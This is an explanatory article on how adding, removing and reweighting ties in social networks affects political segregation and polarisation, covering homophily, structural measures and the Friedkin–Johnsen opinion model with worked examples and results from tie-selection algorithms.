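# Rewiring social networks to increase contact across political divides: adding, removing and reweighting ties, and the effects on polarisation

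## The network, its ties and what is being measured

A social network is a set of people or accounts and the connections between them. Researchers represent it as a graph, in which each person or account is a node and each connection is an edge, or tie. Rewiring the network means deliberately adding ties, removing them, or changing how much each one counts. Researchers have studied rewiring as a possible remedy for political division because people who rarely meet the other side might agree with it more, or at least resent it less, if a platform put them in touch. But contact between opposed groups can leave everyone's opinions unchanged, and the groups can go on disliking each other even if their opinions draw closer.

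Ties can be directed or undirected. Friendship on Facebook is undirected because it is mutual. Following on Twitter (now X) is directed, so a senator with a million followers may follow only two hundred of them back. A tie can also have a weight, which here means how much influence or exposure it carries. Someone who follows 500 accounts may see most of what twenty of them post and almost nothing from the rest, but a plain list of follows doesn't show this difference.

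Platforms can make all three kinds of change. They add ties by suggesting contacts. *Reducing Controversy by Connecting Opposing Views* (2016), for example, looks for the few new ties that would most reduce a score of division. Platforms remove ties by prompting users to unfollow accounts or, less visibly, prevent ties from forming by no longer recommending an account. They reweight ties by ranking the feed, which *Understanding Filter Bubbles and Polarization in Social Networks* (Chitra and Musco, 2019) models as small changes to edge weights. A new ranking takes effect the next time a user opens the app, while a suggested contact has no effect until someone accepts it.

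How researchers define a tie changes the network they measure. Garimella, De Francisci Morales and colleagues (2015), in *Quantifying Controversy on Social Media*, built two networks from the same Twitter conversations. In the follow network, a tie means that one user follows the other, and in the retweet network, it means at least two retweets between them. For a hashtag about a ban on beef in India, the follow network had 9,525 users and 204,332 ties, while the retweet network had 21,590 users and 30,180 ties. Retweets usually signal endorsement, so a retweet network shows who supports whom and leaves out arguments. Earlier research on tweets about US midterm elections, which Garimella and colleagues describe, found left and right sharply separated in the retweet network but not in the mention network, presumably because people mention their opponents to argue with them.

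### Why like connects with like

Homophily is the tendency of similar people to be connected. *Cumulative effects of triadic closure and homophily in social networks* (Asikainen, Iñiguez and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two sources of it: choice homophily, which is a preference for similar people, and induced homophily, which comes from who is around to meet. For example, a Democrat in a heavily Democratic city will have mostly Democratic friends without picking them by party.

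Triadic closure is the tendency of two people who share a contact to become connected. For a long time nobody knew how much of this tendency was caused by the shared contact itself, since two people with a friend in common also tend to be alike and to turn up in the same places. Mosleh, Eckles and Rand (2025), in *Tendencies toward triadic closure*, separated these explanations with a randomised field experiment on Twitter. They found that a shared contact does make two people more likely to connect, but the effect is substantially smaller than earlier observational studies suggested.

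Triadic closure, in which people befriend friends of friends, can reduce homophily even though friends of friends tend to be alike. Suppose there are two large groups of equal size, and three quarters of everyone's ties stay inside their group. A friend of a friend is in the other group if exactly one of the two steps crosses the divide, which has a probability of 2 × 0.75 × 0.25, or 37.5%. If people befriend friends of friends without regard to politics, 37.5% of the new ties cross the divide, against 25% of the old ones, and the network becomes more mixed. This happens because like-minded pairs are often connected already, so a disproportionate share of the triangles still open are between groups.

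*On the Effect of Triadic Closure on Network Segregation* (Abebe, Immorlica and colleagues, 2022) proves the general version for the stochastic block model, a random network in which the probability of a tie between two people depends on whether they belong to the same group. Closing a randomly chosen open triangle raises the share of cross-group ties if and only if the network is already homophilous. Even then, it increases mixing less than joining two people at random. In the example above, a random new tie would cross the divide about half the time.

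Asikainen and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion, that closure amplifies homophily, because of one different assumption. In their model, people turn down some candidates from the other group even when they have a friend in common. A friend of a friend comes from one's own side 62.5% of the time instead of 50%. People then apply their preference to this skewed pool, and each round of new ties skews the next. Fitting the model to a network of political blogs, they estimated that up to about 60% of the apparent preference for one's own side could be amplification of this kind. If people do discriminate among their friends' friends, a platform that recommends mutual contacts may be deepening the divide, even though the feature looks neutral.

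### Echo chambers, online and at home

*A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research* (Hartmann, Wang and colleagues, 2024) takes up the usual definition of an echo chamber as an environment in which people's views harden through repeated contact with others who share them. This definition covers both who meets whom and how the contact affects them, but network data can establish only who meets whom. *The echo chamber effect on social media* does this by comparing each user's political leaning with the average leaning of the accounts that user is tied to. On a scale from −1 to +1, a user at −1 with four contacts at −1 and one at +1 has a neighbourhood average of −0.6. If the two numbers rise and fall together across users, the network is homophilous, but this doesn't show that the contact made anyone more extreme.

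Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 129 studies and found that the evidence for echo chambers depends heavily on the method. Studies of homophily in platform data tend to find echo chambers, while studies of what people see, especially surveys covering a person's whole media diet, tend not to. These results are compatible, since a person can follow only political allies on Twitter and still watch the evening news.

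Brown, Ventura and colleagues (2025), in *The relationship between offline partisan geographical segregation and online partisan segregation*, compared how segregated voters are by party on Twitter with how segregated they are where they live. They matched about 950,000 Twitter accounts to US voter files by name and location. For each voter, they computed the share of the 1,000 nearest registered voters who belonged to the same party, and the equivalent share among the accounts the voter followed. They inferred the party of each followed account from the politicians that account followed.

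| Median share from the voter's own party | Nearest 1,000 voters | Accounts followed on Twitter |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Republicans | 0.57 | 0.51 |

The median Republican on Twitter followed the two sides in nearly equal numbers, which fits poorly with the common view of Twitter as an echo chamber. The pattern held in almost every demographic group. The main exception was Republicans over 60, whose networks were more segregated online than offline. Republicans at the 90th percentile of isolation were also more isolated online than offline, and among the most isolated users of both parties, close to 90% of the accounts they followed were on their own side. People who lived in more mixed neighbourhoods also tended to have more mixed feeds.

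The gap between the medians is only five or six points, and it depends on treating two rather different shares as comparable. Living near someone is not the same as talking to them, although Brown and colleagues found in a survey of 2,270 people that the politics of respondents' neighbours closely tracked the politics of their friends and co-workers. A Twitter account received a score only if it followed at least three of the listed politicians or political organisations, so the comparison leaves out the less political accounts that people follow. The data also describe Twitter before its change of ownership had taken full effect. Still, the same ordering appears in a county-level study, *Physical partisan proximity outweighs online ties in predicting US voting outcomes* (2024), which found, according to PsyPost's *Real world social ties outweigh online networks in predicting of voting patterns*,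 that both home areas and the places where people spend time were more politically segregated than online networks. Anyone hoping to rewire a platform would therefore be starting with a typical user who already has a fair number of ties across the divide, and a minority of heavily segregated users who may have chosen to be so.

### Three things called polarisation

Structural segregation is how sparsely the groups in a network are connected to each other. Opinion polarisation is how far opinions spread around their mean, usually measured as the sum of squared deviations. Affective polarisation is dislike of the other party's supporters relative to one's own. Survey researchers usually measure it with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each side from 0 to 100. Someone who rates their own side 80 and the other side 25 has a gap of 55.

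Authors constantly switch between different meanings of polarisation. *Whose Polarization Is It?* (2026) sorts measures by whether they capture the extremeness of opinions, the clustering of similar people, or the separation between opposed groups. None of the seven established measures it audits combines extremeness with separation, although a casual reader would probably take "polarised" to mean both.

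Structural segregation can change without a change in opinions. Garimella and colleagues computed controversy scores for daily retweet networks in Venezuela around the death of President Hugo Chávez in 2013. The scores dropped on the day his death was announced, then rose again as the election campaign began. Supporters and opponents of Chávez are unlikely to have reconciled in a day. The explanation in the original study is that huge numbers of people, many of them abroad, retweeted the same news and so formed one large community for a day.

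Opinions can also change while ties stay the same, for instance when both sides hear the same convincing news. Affective polarisation is even less closely linked to the network's structure. Two people can come to agree on tax rates and still think the other's party is corrupt, and a new tie to a rude opponent may increase the dislike it was meant to reduce. An ordinary network of friendships or follows doesn't record dislike, since a missing tie may mean hostility or only that two people never met. Some researchers therefore use signed networks, in which ties can be negative, and look for groups that are friendly internally and hostile to each other. *Structural balance in complex networks* (2026), a review of that work, warns that such measures can overestimate polarisation when a system is close to consensus.

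### Measuring the divide

Suppose two political camps have five members each. Each member is tied to everyone else in their own camp, which gives 10 ties per camp, and 2 more ties connect the camps.

The simplest structural measure is the share of all ties that cross between groups. Here it is 2 out of 22, or 9%.

Conductance measures how strongly two parts of a network are connected. It is the number of ties between them divided by the volume of the smaller part, which is the total number of tie-ends its members hold. Each camp has 20 tie-ends from its internal ties and 2 from the cross ties, so conductance is also 2/22. The conductance of a whole network is the lowest value over all ways of cutting it in two, which here is the cut between the camps. The two measures agree only because the camps are the same size. If one camp had 50 members, all tied to each other, the cross share would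 fall to 2 out of 1,237, or 0.16%, while conductance would stay at 9%, because 2 of the small camp's 22 tie-ends would still belong to cross ties.

Assortativity compares the ties inside groups with what chance would produce. Newman, in *Mixing patterns in networks*, defines it as

r = (Σ eᵢᵢ − Σ aᵢbᵢ) / (1 − Σ aᵢbᵢ),

where eᵢᵢ is the fraction of ties that join two members of group i, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the fractions of tie-ends of each kind that attach to that group (the same number when ties have no direction). It equals 1 when every tie stays inside a group and 0 when ties ignore groups. In the two camps, 20/22 of the ties are internal and chance would give one half, so r is 0.82. For comparison, Newman obtained 0.62 for race among heterosexual partners in San Francisco in 1992.

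The random-walk controversy score, which Garimella and colleagues introduced, asks how likely someone is to run into the other side's prominent voices. Pick the best-connected members of each camp. Start a walker at a random member of either camp, let it step along ties at random, and stop it when it reaches any of those prominent members. The score is

RWC = P(A|A) × P(B|B) − P(A|B) × P(B|A),

where P(A|B) is the probability that a walk started in camp A given that it ended in camp B. A score near 1 means that walkers almost never change sides, and a score near 0 means that they cross about as often as they stay.

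The next network has 3 more cross ties, so that each member has one counterpart in the other camp. For comparison, another network has every possible cross tie. The random-walk scores below treat one pair of counterparts as the prominent members.

| | 2 cross ties | 5 cross ties | All 25 cross ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ties that cross | 9% (2/22) | 20% (5/25) | 56% (25/45) |
| Conductance | 9% (2/22) | 20% (5/25) | 56% (25/45) |
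| Assortativity | 0.82 | 0.60 | −0.11 |
| Random-walk controversy | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| Opinion polarisation, camps at −1 and +1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The three new ties more than double the cross share without changing anyone's opinion. Opinions may change later as people influence each other along the new ties, but predicting that requires a theory of influence, which none of the structural measures includes.

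In the last column, everyone is tied to everyone, so the network has no camps, yet assortativity is slightly negative and the random-walk score is above zero. *DSP* (2025) argues that a sound measure should be exactly zero in this case, whatever the sizes of the groups, and that assortativity is questionable because it fails this test. It also cites evidence that assortativity reacts strongly to small changes when groups are barely separated and hardly at all when they are deeply separated, which is where a rewiring project would most need a sensitive measure.

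On real data, the random-walk score is 0.77 for a network of political tweets from the 2010 US midterms and 0.42 for links among US political blogs, a classic example of a divided network. A Facebook network of students and professors at a Brazilian university scores 0.35, close to the blogs, although it is supposedly free of controversy. A karate club of 34 people that is known to have split in two scores only 0.11, and Garimella and colleagues suspect that the network is too small for random walks to be informative.

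Salloum, Chen and Kivelä (2021), in *Separating Polarization from Noise*, tested eight structural scores, including the random-walk score, and found that random networks about as sparse as real ones scored as polarised on all eight. The usual procedure starts with an algorithm that splits the network into two groups, and it does this even when the network has no real division. For a network of tweets about a 2015 British election debate, the random-walk score was 0.57. When Salloum and colleagues kept each user's number of ties but shuffled who was tied to whom, the score was still 0.27. For a Finnish hashtag, #translaw, the shuffled network scored higher than the real one, 0.74 against 0.68.

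Their remedy is to subtract the average score of shuffled networks from the observed score. In a test on 203 Twitter networks that people had labelled as polarised or not, this correction improved the eight measures by 38% to 220% and mattered more than the choice of measure. It is more important when rewiring adds ties, because these scores tend to fall as a network gets denser, even if it has no groups. Adding the same number of ties anywhere might therefore produce some of the fall seen after adding cross-group ties, so a fair test would compare the two.

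## How one tie changes everyone's opinions in the standard model

Most theoretical work on rewiring predicts changes in opinion with a rule that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen proposed in 1990. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, each person has two opinions on an issue, both numbers on a scale such as 0 to 1. The innate opinion never changes, and Chitra and Musco describe it as the view the person would hold in a social vacuum. The expressed opinion is what the person voices after hearing from others. New work on choosing ties, such as *Rewiring the Majority* (2026) and *Fast Computation and Optimization for Opinion-Based Quantities of Friedkin-Johnsen Model* (2026), still starts from this model.

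### Averaging with an anchor

In each round, everyone's expressed opinion becomes the average of their innate opinion and their neighbours' latest expressed opinions:

zᵢ ← (sᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼzⱼ) / (1 + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ),

where sᵢ is person i's innate opinion, zⱼ is neighbour j's expressed opinion and wᵢⱼ is the weight of the tie between them. The innate opinion counts as much as one tie of weight 1, so someone with four such ties gives it a fifth of the total weight.

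Two people with innate opinions 0 and 1 share a tie. After one round both say 0.5. In the next round each averages the other's 0.5 with their own innate opinion, so they move apart again, to 0.25 and 0.75. They then move to 0.375 and 0.625, and the changes shrink until their opinions settle at 1/3 and 2/3. In the older DeGroot model, which has no innate opinions, everyone in a connected network ends up agreeing, so a single tie between two camps would eventually be enough for consensus. Innate opinions allow disagreement to last, and so they also make the pattern of ties matter to the final result.

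Bindel, Kleinberg and Oren (2012), in *How Bad is Forming Your Own Opinion?*, show that this averaging is the same as choosing the opinion with the lowest cost, if the cost to person i is

(zᵢ − sᵢ)² + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ(zᵢ − zⱼ)².

The first term grows as people move away from their own view, and the second grows as they differ more from their neighbours. Opinions settle at a Nash equilibrium, where nobody can lower the sum of their two terms by changing only their own opinion.

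A matrix called the Laplacian, L, gives the resting point directly. It has a row and a column for each person. The diagonal entry is the total weight of that person's ties, and the entry for any two people with a tie is minus the weight of the tie. All other entries are zero. Multiplying L by the list of expressed opinions gives, for each person, the sum of the gaps between their opinion and their neighbours' opinions. At rest, this sum equals the distance between the person's innate and expressed opinions, so s − z = Lz, or

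z = (I + L)⁻¹s,

where I is the identity matrix. In the two-person example, the first person is 1/3 above their innate opinion and 1/3 below their neighbour.

In a connected network, every entry of (I + L)⁻¹ is positive, so each person's innate opinion has some effect on everyone else's expressed opinion. A new tie between two people can therefore change the expressed opinions of people who have no tie to either of them.

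*Minimizing Polarization and Disagreement in Social Networks* (Musco, Musco and Tsourakakis, 2017) proves that when ties are mutual, the mean expressed opinion always equals the mean innate opinion, so a single tie can't change the average. Directed ties can change it. In an example from Bindel and colleagues, a crowd of people with innate opinion 0 all follow one celebrity with innate opinion 1, who follows nobody. Each follower expresses an opinion of 0.5. If the celebrity follows back just one of them, the celebrity's expressed opinion falls to 2/3 and every follower's falls to 1/3. The results below are for mutual ties, so they fit friendships better than follows.

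### Polarisation, disagreement and their sum

Polarisation, P, is again the sum of squared deviations from the mean, but now for expressed opinions. Disagreement, D, is the sum of squared differences in opinion across ties, each multiplied by the tie's weight. Two people who disagree completely but have no tie add to P but not to D.

Musco and colleagues illustrate the difference with three people whose innate opinions are 0, 0 and 1, and one tie to hand out. If it joins persons 1 and 2, who already agree, nobody's opinion changes, so P is 0.667 and D is 0. If it joins persons 1 and 3, the expressed opinions become 1/3, 0 and 2/3. P falls to 0.222, but D rises to 0.111 because there is now a tie with a difference across it. (A summary table in the paper swaps these last two values, but its text has them right.)

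A platform that wanted only to minimise disagreement would choose the first tie. In *Disagreement and Polarization in Two-Party Social Networks*, Yi and Patterson (2019) describe how low disagreement in a network with communities can mean near-consensus inside each community and a wide gap between them. Musco and colleagues therefore proposed minimising the polarisation–disagreement index, P + D. The index is 0.667 for the first tie and 0.333 for the second.

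The two camps of five from the previous section, with innate opinions of −1 and +1, show how the parts of the index change as contact grows.

| | No cross ties | 2 cross ties | 5 cross ties | All 25 cross ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expressed opinions in the +1 camp | 1 | 0.50 for the two with a cross tie, 0.67 for the rest | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| P | 10 | 3.67 | 1.11 | 0.08 |
| D | 0 | 2.33 | 2.22 | 0.83 |
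| P + D | 10 | 6.00 | 3.33 | 0.91 |

With two cross ties, the three members of each camp who have no contact with the other side still move a third of the way to the centre, because they listen to the two members who do. Camps with no contact have no ties to disagree across, so disagreement rises at first and falls only once opinions have moved closer.

Bhalla, Lechowicz and Musco (2021), in *Local Edge Dynamics and Opinion Polarization*, give formulas for this pattern. For two equal camps at −1 and +1, with n people in total and cross ties spread evenly,

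P = n/(qn + 1)² and D = qn²/(qn + 1)²,

where q is the share of possible cross ties that exist. P falls steadily as q grows, while D peaks at q = 1/n, which is one cross tie for every four people. The density of ties inside the camps doesn't appear in either formula. If everyone in a camp says the same thing, ties between them have no gap to close.

### Why a new tie never raises the index

The index has a convenient form. Measure all opinions from the mean, so that P is zᵀz and D is zᵀLz. Their sum is zᵀ(I + L)z, and since (I + L)z = s,

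P + D = zᵀs = sᵀ(I + L)⁻¹s.

The index is the sum of each person's innate opinion times their expressed opinion, both measured from the mean. For the second tie in the three-person example, this is 0 + 1/9 + 2/9, or 0.333 again. The index is high when people keep expressing their innate differences. *A Nearly-Linear Time Algorithm for Minimizing Risk of Conflict in Social Networks* (2023) uses almost the same quantity, without subtracting the mean, under the name "resistance".

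A result from Bindel and colleagues helps to explain why adding a tie can't increase the index. The resting opinions are the ones that minimise

Σ(zᵢ − sᵢ)² + Σ wᵢⱼ(zᵢ − zⱼ)²,

with each tie counted once. A new tie adds one more term to this total, and the term is never negative, so the minimum can't fall. The minimum and the index always add up to Σsᵢ², the polarisation of the innate opinions, which is fixed. If the minimum can't fall, the index can't rise.

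It follows from the same expression that the index is convex in the weights of the ties. For any given set of opinions, the total is a straight-line function of the weights. The minimum of many straight lines is a curve that bends downwards, and the index is a constant minus that curve, so it bends upwards. An algorithm that keeps adjusting weights in whichever direction lowers the index will therefore approach the best possible network and can't get stuck at a local optimum. Musco and colleagues prove convexity with a matrix inequality and also show that D alone isn't convex. Rácz and Rigobon (2022) show in *Towards Consensus* that P alone isn't convex either. The sum is popular partly because it is much easier to optimise than either of its parts.

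The exact effect of one new tie of weight 1 is also known. Bhalla and colleagues and, later, Wang and Kleinberg (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Relevance and Conflict in Online Social Link Recommendations*, show that joining persons i and j lowers the index by

(zᵢ − zⱼ)² / (1 + r).

The quantity r is the gap between the expressed opinions of i and j when i's innate opinion is 1, j's is −1 and everyone else's is 0. It is 2 if neither has any ties and close to 0 if many short paths connect them. Adding a tie therefore lowers the index by between one third and all of the squared gap between the two people's actual expressed opinions. Removing a tie raises the index by (zᵢ − zⱼ)²/(1 − r), which is at least the squared gap.

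The formula favours pairs who express very different opinions but are close together in the network. Wang and Kleinberg acknowledge that the preference for closeness is surprising, since one might expect ties between distant people to bring in more new perspectives. When the opinions are unknown and the planner must average over many possible issues, the best pairs belong to different clusters but are well connected to each other. In a simulated network of two large clusters bridged by two small groups, ties within a cluster had the least effect, and ties between the clusters had the most effect where the bridge between the two people was strongest.

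Any rewiring that lowers the index raises what Wang and Kleinberg call "unhappiness" by the same amount, because the two add up to a constant. Unhappiness is the minimum described above, the sum of people's departures from their own views and their disagreements with neighbours. The total of everyone's individual costs, which counts each disagreement twice, once for each person involved, also adds up to a constant with P. So in a network of mutual ties, whatever lowers polarisation makes people worse off in total by Bindel and colleagues' measure. How much this matters depends on whether the cost represents discomfort. Someone may be glad that a friend talked them out of a mistake, even though the model counts their move away from their innate opinion as a cost.

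### When polarisation rises anyway

The guarantee applies to the sum but not to P. Suppose three people have innate opinions of 0, 0.4 and 1, and persons 1 and 3 already have a tie. The table shows the effect of adding other ties.

| Ties | Expressed opinions | P | D | P + D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 0.333, 0.400, 0.667 | 0.0622 | 0.1111 | 0.1733 |
| 1–3 and 1–2 | 0.350, 0.375, 0.675 | 0.0654 | 0.1063 | 0.1717 |
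| 1–3 and 2–3 | 0.300, 0.500, 0.600 | 0.0467 | 0.1000 | 0.1467 |
| All three | 0.350, 0.450, 0.600 | 0.0317 | 0.0950 | 0.1267 |

A tie between persons 1 and 2 brings their opinions closer together. Person 2 was a moderate, at 0.400 against a mean of 0.467, and the tie pulls them away from the mean, to 0.375. Person 1 moves up slightly, and so does person 3, who listens to person 1, from 0.667 to 0.675. Two of the three people are now further from the mean, and P rises by about 5%. Disagreement depends only on gaps across ties. The gap between persons 1 and 3 narrows from 0.333 to 0.325, which lowers disagreement by more than the small gap across the new tie raises it. D falls by 0.0049 while P rises by 0.0032, so the index improves even though opinions have spread out.

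Rácz and Rigobon found the exact condition for an added tie to lower P. If the tie between i and j gains weight δ, P falls if and only if

−∂P/∂wᵢⱼ > (zᵢ − zⱼ)² × q / (1/δ + r).

The left side is the rate at which P starts to fall as weight is added to the tie. On the right, r is the same as before, and q (no longer the share of cross ties) is the polarisation of the whole network in the same thought experiment, after raising i's innate opinion by 1 and lowering j's by 1. The initial fall has to be steep enough because the benefit shrinks as the weight grows.

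Rácz and Rigobon's formula for the slope gives it a fairly intuitive meaning. Let y be the opinions people would reach if they adopted their expressed opinions as new innate ones and went through the averaging again. The left side is then 2(zᵢ − zⱼ)(yᵢ − yⱼ), and for two people who express different opinions the condition becomes

2(yᵢ − yⱼ)/(zᵢ − zⱼ) > q / (1/δ + r).

So for P to fall, the gap between the two people would largely have to remain after another round of influence. In the example, a second averaging would move person 1 from 0.333 to 0.444, while person 2, who has no ties, would stay at 0.400, so the gap would change sign. For a tie between persons 1 and 2, the left side is −1.33 and the right side is 0.58, so the tie raises P. For a tie between persons 2 and 3, the left side is 1.17, and P falls.

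Rácz and Rigobon show that adding almost any missing tie would raise P for some innate opinions. They also show that a tie between two people with exactly the same neighbours never raises P. In the model, such a tie draws the two people together and leaves everyone else's opinions unchanged, which lowers P, though probably only slightly, even if the tie might look like a way to build an echo chamber.

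Someone who wants opinions to converge should look at P, and in the example above the index would mislead them. Rácz and Rigobon add that disagreement dominates the index in dense networks, because P has one term per person while D has one per tie. In the ten-person network with all its cross ties, D is ten times P.

### Bottlenecks and worst-case opinions

How much social influence can reduce polarisation depends on how many ties people have and on whether the network has a bottleneck. Mathematicians call the conductance of a whole network its Cheeger constant, h. Rácz and Rigobon prove that

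P(s)/(1 + m)² ≤ P(z) ≤ P(s)/(1 + ½d_min h²)²,

where P(s) is the polarisation of the innate opinions, P(z) that of the expressed ones, and d_min the smallest total tie weight that anyone has. The quantity m is the smaller of two numbers: twice the largest total tie weight, and the number of people times the maximum weight of a tie. Wang and Kleinberg give a similar bound for the index.

These bounds are loose. In the ten-person network with five cross ties, h is 0.2 and everyone has five ties, so P must lie between 0.08 and 8.26, and its true value is 1.11. Still, the upper bound means that polarisation can't stay near its innate level in a network where everyone has many ties and no large group is nearly cut off.

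Whatever the innate opinions are, P reaches its lower bound in the complete graph, where everyone has a tie of maximum weight to everyone else. If that weight is 1, the bound is P(s)/(1 + n)². Building such a network is not a practical goal, but a planner can compare an existing network's P with the bound to see how much further it could fall.

The Laplacian's eigenvalues describe bottlenecks more precisely. Some patterns of opinion keep their shape under social influence, which divides everyone's distance from the mean by 1 + λ, where λ is the pattern's eigenvalue. In the ten-person network with five cross ties, opinions of −1 and +1 shrink to −1/3 and +1/3, so λ is 2. Complete agreement has an eigenvalue of 0. The second-smallest eigenvalue, λ₂, is the spectral gap, and its pattern is the division that social influence reduces least. For the ten-person network, the spectral gap is 0 without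 cross ties, 0.63 with two, 2 with five and 10 with all 25.

Any set of innate opinions is a mixture of such patterns. In *Adversarial Perturbations of Opinion Dynamics in Networks*, Gaitonde, Kleinberg and Tardos (2020) consider an adversary, such as a foreign disinformation campaign, that can choose everyone's innate opinions as long as their squares sum to at most R. The adversary maximises the index by putting all of R into the pattern that shrinks least, which makes the index R/(1 + λ₂). Rácz and Rigobon consider a planner who can change ties to limit the polarisation that the same adversary causes. The adversary can raise P to at most R/(1 + λ₂)², so the planner's best defence is to make the spectral gap λ₂ as large as possible.

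By contrast, a pattern with eigenvalue λ produces disagreement of Rλ/(1 + λ)², which is highest when λ is 1. A deep division between groups with hardly any contact produces little disagreement, and so does a division that contact quickly wears away. Gaitonde and colleagues show that any of the patterns can be the adversary's best choice, depending on how much weight people give their neighbours. They also consider people who form their opinions on one network and face disagreement on another, such as online and at work. With some odd exceptions, this gives the adversary more power, because the averaging no longer smooths out differences along the ties where people face disagreement.

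Planning for the worst case doesn't require knowing anyone's opinions, and it suits a network where people discuss many issues. But it can lead planners to add ties that increase polarisation for the opinions people actually hold. In the second three-person example, the tie between persons 1 and 2 raises the spectral gap from 0 to 1 because it connects person 2 to the others. This reduces worst-case polarisation to a quarter of its previous level but increases actual polarisation.

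In real networks, the narrowest bottleneck may also have little to do with politics. Rácz and Rigobon analysed 1,222 US political blogs, giving conservative blogs an innate opinion of 0 and liberal blogs 1. They write that these opinions line up closely with the pattern for the spectral gap, but their figures don't fit that. The two sides are about equal in size, so innate polarisation is about 305. With a spectral gap of 0.169, perfect alignment would leave P at about 223, but they report 36.6, so at most a sixth of the innate variation can lie along that pattern. A likely explanation is that the narrowest bottleneck separates a few peripheral blogs from everyone else, in which case widening it would raise the spectral gap without much reducing the divide between left and right.

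### A model with attraction only

Wang and Kleinberg call this the only model of opinion dynamics whose predictions have been confirmed by a sustained line of experiments with human subjects. However, *Dynamics of opinion polarization* (Biondi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2022) describes the model as validated on small and medium-sized groups, which are far smaller than a platform.

The size of the predicted effects is hard to believe for large networks. The innate opinion always counts as much as one tie, so every new tie dilutes it, and people with hundreds of contacts almost lose their own views. By Bhalla and colleagues' formulas, one cross tie per person reduces polarisation between two equal camps by 89%, however many friends people have on their own side. With twenty cross ties each, the difference between the opinions the camps express would be about a fortieth of the difference between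 their innate opinions. Brown and colleagues found that typical Twitter users had mixed networks, so partisans there should hardly have differed if follows worked like ties in the model. Researchers can give the innate opinion more weight, and Yi and Patterson use a version in which its weight varies from person to person. The predicted effect of a tie then depends on weights that researchers have to estimate.

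A more basic limitation is that ties in the model only pull people together. Two people with a new tie always end up closer than they would have been without it, however far apart they started and however much they dislike each other. Even when P rises, as in the second three-person example, it does so because attraction has pulled a moderate away from the middle, not because anyone has reacted against someone else. The proof that a new tie can't raise the index depends on this, since it requires every tie to add a penalty for differing and never a reward.

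Other models drop the assumption. In *Friedkin-Johnsen Model for Opinion Dynamics on Signed Graphs* (2024), ties can be negative, and people prefer to express the opposite of what their opponents say. In their 2026 review, *Opinion dynamics*, Starnini, Baumann and colleagues treat moving towards others and moving away from them as separate mechanisms. Rácz and Rigobon acknowledge that experiments on contact with opposing views have given mixed results, which a later section examines. They suggest that a planner could allow for this by joining only people whose opinions are close enough to attract each other. That would rule out ties across many of the widest gaps, where the single-tie formula predicts the most benefit.

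## Choosing which ties to add

A platform can suggest only a limited number of new ties, so the problem is to find the ones that would reduce polarisation most. In the usual form of this problem, a planner who knows the network and everyone's innate opinions can add up to k ties, and chooses them to minimise P once opinions have settled.

Trying every combination of new ties is infeasible. One of the networks that Rácz and Rigobon tested has 548 Twitter users and 3,638 ties, which leaves about 146,000 pairs without a tie. There are 10.7 billion ways to choose two of these pairs and about 500 trillion ways to choose three. Rácz and Rigobon added 274 ties, and the number of ways to do that has more than 860 digits. The planner would also have to recalculate everyone's opinions for each combination.

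### One tie at a time

Practical methods choose ties one at a time. The most direct method, greedy selection, calculates how much each missing tie would lower P, adds the one that lowers it most, updates everyone's expressed opinions and repeats. Rácz and Rigobon tested three simpler rules, which also update after every tie but replace the exact calculation with a score for each pair.

| Method | Missing tie it picks | What the planner must know |
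|---|---|---|
| Random | Any | Which ties exist |
| Fiedler vector | The one that best bridges the network's main bottleneck | The whole network, but no opinions |
| Disagreement-seeking | The one with the widest gap in expressed opinion | Expressed opinions and which ties exist |
| Coordinate descent | The one for which P starts to fall fastest | Expressed opinions and the whole network |
| Exact greedy | The one that lowers P most | Expressed opinions and the whole network |

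Disagreement-seeking adds a tie between the two people whose opinions differ most. Coordinate descent ranks pairs by multiplying their current difference of opinion by the difference that would remain after another round of influence. This favours ties between members of separate camps over ties to a lone dissenter, whose friends would soon pull them back towards the group even without a new tie.

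The Fiedler vector, the pattern of opinion associated with the spectral gap, assigns each person a number, and the method joins the two people whose numbers differ most. Rácz and Rigobon prove that adding a tie of weight 1 increases the spectral gap by at most the square of this difference. They also guarantee a minimum increase, but only if the third-smallest eigenvalue exceeds the second-smallest by more than 2.

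The three rules often agree. In the two camps of five with two cross ties, P is 3.67. Under all three rules, the next tie joins two people who have no contact with the other side, which lowers P to 2.41. A tie between two people who each already have a cross tie would lower it only to 2.91.

The methods give different results in the earlier example, where the innate opinions are 0, 0.4 and 1 and persons 1 and 3 share a tie. Person 2 has no ties, so the Fiedler method gives the same score to a tie with person 1 and a tie with person 3, although the first would raise P and the second would lower it. Disagreement-seeking and coordinate descent both select the tie with person 3.

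### Results on six networks

Rácz and Rigobon added n/2 ties to each of six networks, where n is the number of nodes, so the average node gained one tie. This increased the number of ties by 3% to 10%. Three networks come from real data: the Twitter users who had tweeted about an election in Delhi, Reddit users who had posted about politics, and the 1,222 US political blogs. The other three are simulated networks of 1,000 people. In one, every pair is equally likely to have a tie. Another has two communities with opposed opinions, and the last has a few highly connected hubs.

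| Polarisation P | Before | Random | Fiedler vector | Disagreement-seeking | Coordinate descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 0.1664 | 0.1011 | 0.0754 | 0.0221 | 0.0200 |
| Reddit | 0.0053 | 0.0035 | 0.0013 | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |
| Political blogs | 36.6 | 22.1 | 15.1 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Random network | 0.2422 | 0.2185 | 0.2011 | 0.1432 | 0.1420 |
| Two communities | 3.526 | 2.579 | 1.814 | 1.774 | 1.767 |
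| Hub-dominated network | 1.71 | 1.35 | 1.23 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

Adding ties reduces P much more when people's opinions are known. On the blogs, random ties cut P by 40%, the Fiedler method by 59% and the two opinion-aware methods by 78%. On Twitter, coordinate descent cut P by 88%.

The Fiedler method nearly matches the others on the simulated communities, where the bottleneck runs between the two sides. On the blogs, it leaves almost twice as much polarisation as the others. This is another reason to doubt Rácz and Rigobon's belief that the bottleneck in the blog network also follows the political divide.

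The Fiedler method was designed to protect against the worst possible set of opinions, and it does this better than coordinate descent. On Twitter, the ties it chose reduced the calculated worst-case polarisation by 78%, compared with 36% for those chosen by coordinate descent.

P can fall sharply while segregation changes little. In the blog network, disagreement-seeking cut P by more than three quarters but lowered assortativity only from 0.81 to 0.75. The model predicts that 611 well-placed ties among nearly 17,000 will bring opinions together even though the network remains heavily segregated.

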